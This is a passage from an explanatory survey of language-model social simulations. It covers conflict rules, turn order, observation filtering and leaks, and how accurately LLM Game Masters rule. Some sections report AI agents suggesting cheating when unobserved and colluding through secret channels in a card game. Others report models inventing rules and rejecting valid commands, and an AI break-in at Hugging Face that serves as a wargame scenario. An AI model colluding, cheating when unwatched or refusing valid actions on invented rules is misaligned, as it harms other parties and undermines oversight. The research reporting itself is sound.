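| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 8.33% | 3.167 | 100% |

The result of joint rejection doesn't depend on order at all, but it was by far the worst rule at the doorway, 59 percentage points behind random tickets (95% interval 50 to 68). The scripted agents took the shortest path and planned again after each step, so two agents who wanted the same cell could keep blocking each other. In the market, Ana and Ben could both try to buy the lantern all day without either of them getting it.

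Sequential commitment did well at the doorway but slowed agents moving in a line. If the code handles the agent at the back first, the cell ahead of it is still occupied and its move fails. The other rules consider all the moves together, so the whole line can advance at once.

Even the priority rules allowed fewer moves than were possible. In 120 random situations, at most 495 legal moves could have been made. Random tickets allowed 488, fixed and rotating priority 487 each, joint rejection 465 and sequential commitment 451. A priority rule picks a winner for each cell and doesn't pick another if something further along then blocks the winner.

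A rule can still be unfair. Fixed priority had the highest completion rate at the doorway, but it favours the same agents in every contest. Random tickets gave four agents roughly equal shares of 1,000 draws, with 254, 273, 224 and 249 wins. An individual agent can still have a long run of bad luck, like the 6.94% who failed at least eight times in a row. If there is only one lantern, Ben gets only one draw and can't make up for a loss later.

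Chen and colleagues also tested *overbooking*, which is the lantern problem with objects of limited capacity. They sent four users to an object with room for one, two, three or four, in every possible order. In 72 of the 96 cases, there were too many users. An older version of their software, kept for comparison, overbooked the object in all 72. Joint rejection and sequential commitment never did. But when there were too many users, joint rejection let nobody in, even if there was room for three of the four. Sequential commitment filled every place.

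Running a simulation again may not reproduce a disputed outcome, because a language model's rulings can vary. In their last test, Chen and colleagues instead recorded every change of state in a journal and rebuilt the run from it without calling any model. In 12 scripted runs, the rebuilt states matched all 156 saved checkpoints. The researchers then damaged the journals in 1,332 ways, for example by deleting, altering or swapping records, and the software detected every case.

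That success depended on a separately stored copy of the final record. Without it, journals missing their last steps passed the check in all 144 cases. A person who can edit both the journal and the copy can also make a false history pass. An experimenter could use a replay to find out which tickets Ana and Ben drew, but not whether a random draw was a sensible way to sell lanterns.

All the benchmark agents were scripted, so the doorway results are only limited evidence about language models. A language model that kept failing might step aside, which would make joint rejection less harmful, or both agents might step aside at once. Chen and colleagues looked for evidence in 30 archived runs with language-model agents. The usable part contained 5,379 proposed actions, but only 150 were moves, and no two valid moves competed for the same cell. Switching between the five rules therefore changed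 nothing. A few newer trials used live models, and one produced a single contested step before a server error ended it. So no balanced comparison of the rules with language-model agents exists yet. The archived runs also suggest that the choice of rule may rarely matter in a spacious world where agents mostly do things other than move.

### Who speaks next

In a conversation, agents compete for the next turn. Suppose Ben got the lantern, and Ana wants to offer him 9 coins for it, but Cleo also wants to speak. If the Game Master gives Cleo the turn and the conversation moves on, Ana may never make her offer. Choosing the speaker is a ruling because it decides whose attempt to speak succeeds.

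*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) uses an account of turn-taking by the sociologist Harvey Sacks and his colleagues. The current speaker can pick the next one, as in "What about you, Alice?". Otherwise, anybody may begin, and if nobody does, the same speaker may continue. When anybody may begin, the transcript doesn't determine who will, because that depends on private motives. The paper therefore argues against relying on the transcript to predict the next speaker and for giving agents "inner thoughts" that can prompt them to speak.

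Even so, language models are good at predicting who will speak next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) found that language models predicted the next speaker in recordings of real meetings better than people did, even though the models had no audio or video. Both the models and the people had difficulty when the speaker changed often.

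If the Game Master always picks the most likely speaker, an agent who has been quiet may never get a turn, even when each prediction is good. A study of who dominates discussions would then partly measure the Game Master's predictions. An alternative is to ask every agent whether it wants to speak and apply an explicit rule when several do. This requires an extra model call for each agent at every turn.

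Concordia's sequential engine can use a preset turn order or let the Game Master generate one. Google DeepMind added a fixed order to its dialogue Game Master in August 2025. In March 2026 it added a check on the name the language model returns, because a name that matched no participant could crash the engine.

A fixed order is easy to repeat, but it can change the result. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then decide by majority vote. They tested ten pairings of models on 798 questions and changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last. Among questions where the two sides disagreed beforehand and the debate ended with one side's answer, the stronger model's answer won 79.84% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last.

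The group's accuracy changed far less, from 68.78% to 66.43%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy might have missed most of the effect. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points, recovering a little under half of what it had lost.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others that found the opposite pattern, with later viewpoints carrying more weight. The agents had written their viewpoints independently, and the researchers varied only their order in the prompt. Unlike in a debate with turns, an early viewpoint couldn't influence what the others wrote. So a simultaneous engine doesn't remove order effects from a conversation either, because each agent's next observation has to list the statements in some order.

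Order effects may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents at first leaned further right if the Republican opened and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, whether a neutral or a partisan agent had opened mostly no longer mattered.

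In bargaining, the first offer tends to pull the price towards it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that even agents on the other side of the market, who had made no offer yet, reacted to the first one. In simulated camera sales, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a seller who opened at $550 generally sold for more than one who opened at $520, and that the average price was lower still when the buyer opened.

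In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), who went first made little difference to whether the agents reached a deal. They did so 98.4% of the time when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did, after about three rounds in both cases. This doesn't contradict the camera experiment, which measured the price of the deal. An experimenter who only counts deals could probably let either side open, but one who studies prices should let each side open in half of the runs.

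## How is what each agent sees limited?

Suppose Ana and Ben both try to buy the last lantern, the Game Master settles the matter with a random draw, and Ana wins. The event statement in the Game Master's memory might be: "Ana pays 8 coins and takes the last lantern, so Ben goes without." Ana now has 2 coins and Ben still has 9. Cleo is outside the market. The Game Master now has to decide what each of them finds out:

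| Agent | Observation | What the agent doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "Ana pays 8 coins and takes the lantern. She has 2 coins left. Ben wanted it too." | That Ben has 9 coins |
| Ben | "Ana buys the last lantern before Ben can pay. Ben still has 9 coins." | That Ana has 2 coins left |
| Cleo | Nothing | That there was a sale |

Since the price was 8 coins, Ben can work out that Ana had at least 8, but he can't tell whether she has any left.

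Small differences in these texts can change what happens next. If Ben offers to buy the lantern from Ana, she has to guess how much he can pay. But if her observation had ended with "Ben, who still has 9 coins, looks disappointed", she could ask for 9. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) treat "observation formation" as a design choice separate from resolution. They want researchers to specify it explicitly because how much agents can observe may strongly affect their behaviour.

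### From one world state to several observations

In Concordia's published equation for observations, oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fᵒ(zₜ₊₁)), the *i* on the left identifies the agent, but nothing on the right depends on *i*. Taken literally, this means the language model would get the same prompt for Ana, Ben and Cleo, so their observations could differ only by chance.

The code supplies the missing term through a method called *partial_state*, which each of the Game Master's components has in addition to the method that returns its full state. It takes a player's name and returns only what that player may know. In Vezhnevets and colleagues' example, the full state of the location component is "Alice is at the pub; Bob is at the gas station", while Alice's partial state contains only her own location. If zₜ(i) stands for the partial states for agent *i*, an equation closer to the code would be oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(·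 | fᵒ(zₜ₊₁(i))). Before an agent's turn, the code sends the partial states straight to the agent, without using the language model.

Partial states work well for lasting facts, such as where Ana is and how many coins she has. Events need another mechanism, because who notices an event depends on what happened. For a sale in the market, a rule that everyone at the stall notices might be enough. Under the same rule, no pickpocket at the stall could steal unnoticed, so for thefts the designer might ask a language model whether the victim noticed.

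Filtering in code is safer where a rule can do it. If code removes Ben's balance before anything reaches a language model, the model can't mention it. But a model that judges who noticed a theft has to read about the theft first, and then only its instructions stop it from naming the thief in the victim's observation.

In Concordia, each agent stores its observations in its own memory. If all the agents shared one memory, filtering what each one observes would achieve little. *Echoing* (2025), a study of conversations between agents, similarly gives each agent its own version of the conversation history, its own record of the software tools it has used, and its own goal. After the sale, Ben's memory contains his failed purchase, the Game Master's contains both balances, and Cleo's contains nothing about lanterns. If Cleo asks Ben what happened, his agent has only Ben's memory to draw on,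 and it can also lie.

### Private messages, late news and false news

Agents often need to speak to some of the others without the rest hearing. The simulator in *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every message an optional list of recipients. If the list is empty, everyone receives the message, and otherwise only the agents on the list do. Ordinary code can deliver these messages perfectly because it doesn't have to judge who might have overheard, but a designer who wants agents to eavesdrop has to add that ability.

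An observation can also arrive late or be false. The Prussian umpires' reports from the field could be out of date by the time a player read them, and a simulated messenger can also be slow. The formal game's observation rules use probabilities, so a designer could give Cleo a 10% chance of hearing that Ben bought the lantern. Delays require a little more work because these rules depend only on the step that has just happened. The world state has to store news from three steps ago as an undelivered message until it arrives.

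When news is false, the Game Master must also keep it separate from its record of events. If it records "Ben bought the lantern" as an event, it may later let Ben light his way home with a lantern he doesn't have.

### How private facts leak

The simplest way to leak private information is to give every agent the same history. Sotopia, the two-agent simulator that YS and colleagues extended, broadcast one shared observation each turn. This is harmless when everything one agent says is meant for the other, but with a third agent, a private message can reach someone who shouldn't see it. If Ana whispers to Ben that she would sell the lantern for 9 coins, Cleo can read the offer too. The extended version prevents this by building a separate observation for each agent on every turn.

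A narrator can also mention a private fact, as in the sentence about Ben's 9 coins. Language models easily make this mistake because stories routinely tell the reader what a character owns, wants or fears. The sentence reads well, so an experimenter skimming the log may not notice that it went to the wrong agent.

Rejection messages are a less obvious way for agents to learn private information. In the earlier example, the purse component explains a failed payment with "Ana cannot pay 12 coins, because she has 10". Ana already knows her balance, so telling her is harmless. But if Cleo tries to steal 5 coins from Ana after the sale, the same template would produce "Cleo cannot take 5 coins, because Ana has 2", and Cleo would learn Ana's exact balance. The designer can prevent this by giving the full reason to the Game Master and telling Cleo only that the theft failed.

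Even that reveals something, because Cleo could try to take 4 coins, then 3, then 2, and the first success would show how much Ana had. A real pickpocket can't keep trying without consequences, so each attempt in the simulation should take time or risk discovery.

The last leak occurs when one model writes several characters. In the market, the Game Master writes the stallholder's lines from a prompt that lists what is in every purse. If the lantern has no fixed price and Ana, who has 10 coins, asks what he wants for it, the model may well answer "10", using information the stallholder shouldn't have. No filter on observations would catch this, because Ana has received nothing she shouldn't know. To avoid the leak, the designer can make the stallholder an agent with his own memory, or generate his lines from a separate prompt that leaves out the customers' purses.

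### One writer or several

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference it makes when a single model writes every character. They simulated 90 social situations from Sotopia, such as haggling over an antique chair, in three ways. In the first, one language model knew everything about both characters and wrote the whole conversation in one go. In the second, each character had a separate agent that didn't know the other's goal. In the third, the separate agents could see each other's goals and secrets.

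With five pairs of characters per situation, there were 450 simulations for each model and setting. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10:

| Who writes the conversation | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Separate agents shown each other's secrets | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One all-knowing writer | 8.44 | 8.40 |

The middle row helps explain the gap between the other two. For Mixtral, sharing the secrets closed almost nine-tenths of the gap (0.81 of 0.91 points). For GPT-3.5, it closed only about a third (0.50 of 1.49), so most of the gap came from having one writer compose both sides.

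The type of task mattered too. In a cooperative task where two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common, the agents who knew each other's secrets scored about as well as the all-knowing writer. In a bargaining task, these agents did significantly worse than the writer.

A likely explanation is that missing information was the only obstacle in the cooperative task. Both strangers wanted the same thing. In the example Zhou and colleagues give, each stranger has a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. An agent that can see both lists only has to find the name they share.

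Bargainers also want different things, however much they know about each other. Suppose Ana won't sell her lantern for less than 9 coins and Ben won't pay more than 7. Telling them each other's limits gives neither a reason to give way, and may help them see sooner that they should walk away. An all-knowing writer has no stake in the price and can just write that both agree. It reached a deal in 94% of the bargaining conversations, compared with 30% for the separate agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

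To measure leakage in the cooperative task, the researchers recorded how far into the conversation the mutual friend's name first came up, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 for the all-knowing writer and 0.39 for separate agents. In one of the writer's conversations, a guest makes some small talk and then asks whether the other guest knows Jacob, the mutual friend. A guest choosing at random among his five friends would name Jacob only one time in five.

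Human raters found the all-knowing writer's conversations more natural, apparently in part because the separate agents were long-winded. An experimenter who compared the two methods by reading a few logs would therefore probably choose the all-knowing writer, even though it leaks information between characters. A model trained on such conversations can also reproduce their patterns. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by an all-knowing writer, separate agents using the trained model closed 93% of their deals. The researchers attributed this to a more agreeable style, which let the agents reach agreement without really negotiating.

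The study's findings about what models can do are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old. GPT-4 also assigned the goal scores and judged whether the characters had made a deal. The measure of when a name first appears depends much less on a judge's opinion, so it is probably the strongest evidence of leakage.

Keeping the conditions apart also proved difficult. The example prompt for the separate-agent condition hides Benjamin's goal and friends from the other guest, Donovan, but includes Benjamin's secret, that he comes from a wealthy oil family and rejects its fortune. If the experiment used the prompt as printed, Donovan saw private information that this condition was designed to hide. The secret wouldn't have helped anyone find Jacob, but a similar slip could matter in another scenario.

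Readers often can't tell which method a simulation used. The paper on Joon Sung Park and colleagues' well-known 2023 simulation of a small town didn't specify the method, so Zhou and colleagues had to look through the simulation's code. They found that the first version generated conversations in much the same way as their own all-knowing writer. They recommend publishing a "simulation card" with each study, listing, among other things, what information the agents lacked about one another.

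### What newer models do with private information

YS and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5, on a harder version of the problem. Their 160 scenarios put three to five agents in workplaces where each knows things the others need and things they mustn't find out. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer have to plan layoffs without revealing which employee is on protected leave. These were the results with a basic prompt, where 1 is the best possible score in the first two columns:

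| Model | Sharing what it should | Asking the right agent | Rate of severe privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.751 | 0.216 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.635 | 0.183 | 10.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.613 | 0.211 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.543 | 0.159 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.492 | 0.134 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.438 | 0.153 | 9.2% |

Separate agents still have trouble getting information that others have. In 79.8% of the cases where an agent failed to ask properly for something it needed, it never asked at all. Most useful exchanges happened in the first four rounds, although conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average.

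Another language model, GPT-5.2, assigned the scores, but two of the researchers checked 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of its decisions correct. The study doesn't compare the agents with an all-knowing writer, so it doesn't show whether the gap Zhou and colleagues found has narrowed.

The privacy violations in this table happened because agents revealed secrets, for example by posting them in the public channel. The simulator worked correctly, delivering each message only to the listed recipients. With the basic prompt, 30.9% of the scenarios contained at least one violation. This fell to 12.8% when a separate model call before each turn analysed what the other agents knew and wanted. The agents didn't become more secretive in general. GPT-4o's rate of violations dropped from 9.2% to 1.9%, while its score for sharing useful information rose from 0.44 to 0.52.

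An experimenter needs to distinguish this kind of disclosure from a leak by the Game Master. If Ana complains to Cleo that the lantern left her with only 2 coins, Cleo should know Ana's balance, and Ana's disclosure may be what the experimenter wants to study. If Cleo learns the balance from a careless rejection message, the experiment has a bug. Cleo can make the same remark later in either case, so the experimenter has to trace how she learned it.

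Neither Zhou and colleagues nor YS and colleagues measured how often a Game Master's own observations give away private facts. A designer could test this by giving Ben a secret that contains a made-up word, then searching the texts sent to Ana and Cleo for that word. If the word appears there before Ben has said it to anyone, the Game Master has leaked it. The test would miss paraphrases, but it would take almost no effort.

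Groups can also fail when no information leaks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks that a group can solve only by combining what its members separately know. According to a summary in *Consilience* (2026), groups of agents from 15 models often had enough information between them but still agreed on a wrong answer. Larger models and better reasoners didn't reliably do better.

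Groups of people also have difficulty sharing information. *Consilience* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of human experiments, which found that groups spent more time on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Some failure to share information is therefore realistic in a simulated committee, and giving every agent all the facts or using an all-knowing writer would remove it.

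### What agents do in private

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated students. Its findings are narrower than the claim researchers sometimes cite it for, which is that cheating and cooperation appear only when agents have private channels and something at stake. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment in roughly this way.

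In their simulator, an agent sees and hears only what happens in its own room. A professor set five assignments for three students, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers combined three policies on late work with three levels of pressure, such as a midterm exam or an especially hard assignment, and ran each combination five times. They did this first with everyone in a single room and then with a classroom, an office and a work room that the professor never entered.

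No student suggested cheating in any of the 45 single-room runs. With separate rooms, students suggested it in at least six of 45 runs, and how often depended on the professor's policy on late work. No student did so when late work carried no penalty. With a moderate penalty, students did so in one of the five runs at each of the two higher levels of pressure. When the professor refused late work, they did so in one run at each of the two lower levels and in more than one at the highest. If such suggestions were equally likely in both layouts, the chance of six cases all falling in the separate-room runs would be about 1.3%.

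The researchers think the students behaved in the single room because the professor was always there. That is plausible, but the layouts differed in other ways. In the single room, a student could only speak to everybody at once, and the version with more rooms added instructions about where to go and when. The experiment therefore can't separate fear of being overheard from having more chances to chat with classmates. A useful test would keep the rooms and instructions the same but let the professor listen in, with and without the students' knowledge.

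The "stakes" come from a separate experiment about returning a shopping cart. It had only one agent, so it involved no cooperation or private messages. The shopper usually returned the cart when the description mentioned "a child", but did so less often when it said the child was five months old. Sreedhar and colleagues concluded that prompts should make clear what is at stake. They did not test whether cheating needs both stakes and a private channel.

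In another of their experiments, players cooperated more without privacy. Four players each received $20 and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They gave about 35% of their money on average when they told a moderator their contribution in a separate room, and about 60% when they had to announce it in front of the others. Human players also give more in public, but a review of 71 laboratory studies put the difference at only about 6 percentage points. The difference in the simulation was about four times as large, though this estimate is rough because each condition had only five games.

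Private channels can also help agents collude against others. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, in which two players used a secret channel. These pairs exchanged 1,869 messages, of which 79.6% revealed the sender's hidden cards and 73.7% contained an agreement not to challenge each other's moves. The messages were classified by searching for patterns in their wording, so the percentages may be slightly off. They also cover only pairs that were already using the channel, so they don't show how often agents would choose to collude.

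*Colosseum* (2026) tests whether giving agents secret channels, with everything else unchanged, leads them to collude without being told to. Messages on these channels pass through a shared record that the researchers can read, so they are secret only from the other agents.

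## How accurate and consistent are a language model's rulings?

Suppose Ana, who has 10 coins, offers 8 for the lantern, and the Game Master rules that she can't afford it. Anyone can check her balance and see that the ruling is wrong. Now suppose she tries to talk the stallholder down to 6 coins. The simulation's rules don't determine whether he agrees, so it is much harder to say that a ruling is wrong. But an experimenter can ask the same model to rule on the attempt again and see whether the answer changes.

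A ruling is accurate if it matches the rules and facts of the simulated world. A judge (the model that makes the rulings) is consistent if it rules the same way each time it is given the same attempted action. Researchers have tested both, using quite different methods.

### Rulings with a known right answer

The cleanest way to test a language model's accuracy is to give it a job that ordinary code can also do and compare the results. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 167 small software systems, such as one that manages investment funds and one that checks login codes. In each of 400 cases, the model received the complete state of the system, an agent's command, and the program code for that command. It had to predict the message the agent would get back, which corresponds to the agent's observation, and every change to the stored data, which corresponds to the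 world state. The researchers then ran the code and checked whether both predictions matched its results exactly.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a command should have changed nothing, the models left the data alone in at least 99% of cases. When it should have changed something, they got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Switching on the models' reasoning modes, in which they work through a problem before answering, raised those scores only slightly, to between 19% and 25%.

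A larger set of 1,300 cases, with 100 for each number of changes, shows how quickly accuracy falls:

| Changes to the stored data | Cases with the right new state, from worst model to best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 4 | 11–19% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

When Ana buys the lantern, four quantities change: her coins, the stall's coins, her lanterns and the stall's lanterns. This update is easier than most of the benchmark's commands, so a model would probably score much higher than 11–19% on it. But the models in the benchmark had the complete state and the exact rules, which is more than many Game Masters get. The results are a good reason to let code handle the coins and lanterns.

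Difficulty depends on the variety of changes a command makes as well as their number. One command blocked ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, and all six models tested on it got it right because the ten changes followed a single pattern. The models did worse when one command changed several different things, and they often missed side effects. For example, returning a piece of equipment should have updated four values and added a new record to a log. GPT-5.4 was the only model to get all four values right, but it made up the wrong identifier for the new record.

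Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In one login case, five values had to change. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but its login time was 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. It couldn't have predicted the right time, because the code read it from the computer's clock when it ran. Values like this appeared in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures must have had another cause.

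Some models invented rules. One command added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real code accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid and the code didn't check them. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. The models probably applied checks that are common in real software instead of following the code they had.

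The most worrying failures in a simulation are the ones that nobody notices. With four of the seven models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states with three or more changes came with exactly the right message. In the market, Ana would read that she has bought the lantern while the world state still has it on the stall. Her agent can't detect the error. It can be noticed only if Ben buys the same lantern, perhaps twenty steps later, and even then each sentence in the log looks reasonable by itself.

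Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for this job. It got the state right in 45.3% of all 400 cases, including those without changes, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. It has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so a Game Master doesn't necessarily need the largest model. But in cases with five changes, the small model was right only 2% of the time.

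### When the simulator is a language model

In *OccuBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a role closer to a Game Master's. Their benchmark contains 382 workplace tasks, such as moving patients between rooms in an emergency department. One model is the agent, and another simulates the workplace's software by reading each command and writing the reply. The simulating model gets a description of the starting state, but no code tracks later changes, so it has to work them out from the conversation.

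The researchers ran the same eight agents with three simulators. The agents completed 67.9% of the tasks on average when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 was the most successful agent under all three simulators, so a model that performs well as an agent can still be a poor simulator.

The comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash, because the researchers used it to build the tasks and removed those that agents couldn't solve in its simulations. Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same disadvantage as GPT-5.2, though, and the agents' average fell by only 4.5 points with Qwen.

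Hu and colleagues give three examples in which they say the agent acted correctly and failed only because GPT-5.2 simulated the workplace badly. The printed logs make at least two of them less clear:

- **Invented rooms.** GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms to the emergency department, and the agent put a patient in one of them. The rooms were the simulator's mistake. But the instructions told the agent to use the room that another patient had just left, so the agent made a mistake too.
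- **A missing colleague.** The agent had to pass an urgent problem to a database specialist, and GPT-5.2 left the right person, Raj, off the list. However, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and Raj is tier 2. With Gemini 3 Flash, it had asked for tier 2 or above. An accurate simulator would have left Raj out as well.
- **An invented rule.** GPT-5.2 refused a customer's return because the 30-day limit had passed. The researchers object that the task had no such rule. But the order record showed a 30-day return window, and a real shop might well have refused.

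The second example matters most to anyone who checks a Game Master by reading logs. The two runs appeared to have the same sequence of commands, but the replies differed because of a single digit in the agent's query.

The agents' rankings changed less than their scores. Of the 28 possible pairs of agents, 24 came out in the same order whether the simulator was Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Plus. The researchers conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings. This is reasonable for the top three agents, which kept their places, but Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10.2 points with one simulator and lost by 2.3 with the other. Two simulators can also agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with running code.

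### Where no rulebook exists

Liu and colleagues could mark every answer because the code defined what was right. They note that their benchmark measures how well a model reproduces specified behaviour, and that worlds with unwritten rules need separate tests. A model's score may not show how well it predicts, for example, a stallholder's response to haggling. The benchmark tests the part of the Game Master's job that code could do anyway. The reason to use a language model is the rest of the job, for which no comparable test exists.

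A Game Master may sometimes need to make things up. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, present Snow Globe, a program that runs wargames in which players can propose anything they can describe. One language model plays each side, and another combines their plans into an account of what happens next. Many important events in a real crisis, such as a riot or a terrorist attack, would not be in any player's plan, so the second model has to invent them. Hogan and Brennen got it to do so by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its prompt.

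They argue that this is the ability people call hallucination when a model makes up a fact. They think a model that never hallucinated would create more problems than it solved, because it could only repeat what was already in its input.

The argument works only for gaps in the world state, not for facts the simulation already contains. If nothing says whether it is raining in the market, the Game Master can decide that it is, and the decision can't be false. It can also usefully invent a new passer-by, but adding a second lantern to a stall that has only one is an error. Hogan and Brennen make a similar distinction in practice when they list inventing plans the players never stated as one of the model's two common faults. A designer can allow new events and still check each one against the grounded variables and the players' own words.

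Hogan and Brennen also point out that an open-ended game has no single correct outcome, so they run it many times and look at the range. In one test, the leaders of two fictional countries were either "doves", who wanted to avoid war at all costs, or "hawks", who would accept one. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, in 4 with a dove and a hawk, and in 14 with two hawks. It makes sense that conflict was more common with more hawks, but Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the exact frequencies seriously.

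Such frequencies are hard to interpret because they mix several kinds of variation. War in 4 of 20 runs could mean that the situation carries a 20% risk of war, that the leaders chose different plans each time, or that the judge ruled differently on the same plans. It helps to have the judge state only the chance of success and let a die roll decide the outcome. An experimenter can then keep the plans and the die roll fixed, ask for the ruling again, and see how much the judge's rulings vary.

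### Rigid, semi-rigid and free rulings

Wargamers have argued about how much freedom to give the judge since Verdy du Vernois proposed throwing out the dice and tables in 1876. They call this part of a game *adjudication*, and the US Naval War College's handbook distinguishes three methods. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applies them to language models and adds a panel of several judges. If Ana tries to talk the stallholder down to 6 coins, they would work roughly like this:

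| Method | Who sets Ana's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Rigid | A fixed rule or table. |
| Semi-rigid | A rule gives a starting number, and the judge can adjust it, for example because the stallholder is about to close. |
| Free | The judge, who considers the situation and picks a number. |
| Panel | Several judges, who each estimate the chance separately. The median estimate counts. |

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) treats how much the outcome depends on the judge and how much it depends on chance as two separate dimensions. For example, code can apply a rigid rule without dice when it checks whether Ana can pay, and a judge who is free to decide the outcome can still roll a die for it.

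Rigid rules work best where there is data to base them on. In slides on dice and risk in wargames, Mouat (2025) lists trials and historical analysis as sources for the performance of weapons. He lists politics, morale and influence as unmeasurable matters, in which human nature or a lack of data plays a larger part. Simulations of social life mostly deal with such unmeasurable matters, so their designers have few existing rule tables to copy.

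Taking the median of a panel's estimates limits the effect of one eccentric judge. If five judges put Ana's chance at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 95%, the mean is 57% but the median is 50%. The judges should write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's, because the first estimate shared may otherwise influence the rest.

### The same die roll under two rulings

To compare the methods, Epstein took 378 actions from nine completed games. The games covered a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what investigators could prove afterwards. A fixed script supplied the actions of all seven roles, including the regulator and the investigators. For each action, the player states the chance of success and gives reasons for and against. The judge sets a difficulty and a bonus or penalty, and the computer rolls a 20-sided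 die. The action succeeds if the roll, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, equals or exceeds the difficulty.

Under the rigid method, a formula sets the difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5 + 1

The formula rounds the result of the division and keeps the difficulty between 1 and 20. The bonus is the number of reasons for minus the number of reasons against, capped at 3 in either direction, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

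Suppose Ana puts her chance of getting the lower price at 60%. She gives two reasons why the stallholder should agree, and there are no reasons against. The difficulty is (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9, and her bonus is 2. The die shows 10, so her total is 10 + 2 = 12. This is more than 9, so she gets the lantern for 6 coins.

Now suppose a free judge rules on the same attempt, setting the difficulty at 12 and giving no bonus. The die still shows 10, which is less than 12, so Ana fails. This example is Epstein's except for the market setting, and the free judge in it was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

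Most rolls would have produced the same outcome under both rulings. Under the formula, Ana succeeds with a 7 or higher, a 70% chance. Under the free ruling, she needs a 12 or higher, a 45% chance. Only rolls of 7 to 11, a quarter of the total, lead to different outcomes. In general, if one ruling gives an attempt the chance *p* and another gives it *q*, the probability that their outcomes differ with the same roll is |p − q|. A judge can therefore assign a different chance every time it rules without changing most outcomes.

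Epstein gave the same actions to the same judges twice, with the same die rolls. The share of outcomes that changed is the *run-to-run disagreement*:

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game had 42 actions, so a second run would change one to three outcomes per game under the semi-rigid method and about six or seven under the free one. By the formula above, a disagreement of 15% means the chances moved by around 15 percentage points on average, or three numbers on the die.

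As Epstein expected, a judge given a starting number varies less than one without, but this isn't only because judges copy the number. Under the semi-rigid method, Gemini kept the formula's difficulty in 92.9% of its rulings and Opus in only 16.4%, yet Opus was more consistent. Opus seems to have made much the same adjustments each time.

The choice of model mattered less than the method. When Epstein replaced Opus with Gemini under the free method, 17.5% of outcomes changed, but roughly 14.7% would have changed if each model had ruled again. The gap of about 3 percentage points was similar under the semi-rigid method, and nine games are too few to be sure that it is real. A researcher who tries a second model as Game Master and gets different results should therefore run the first model again before attributing the difference to the change of model.

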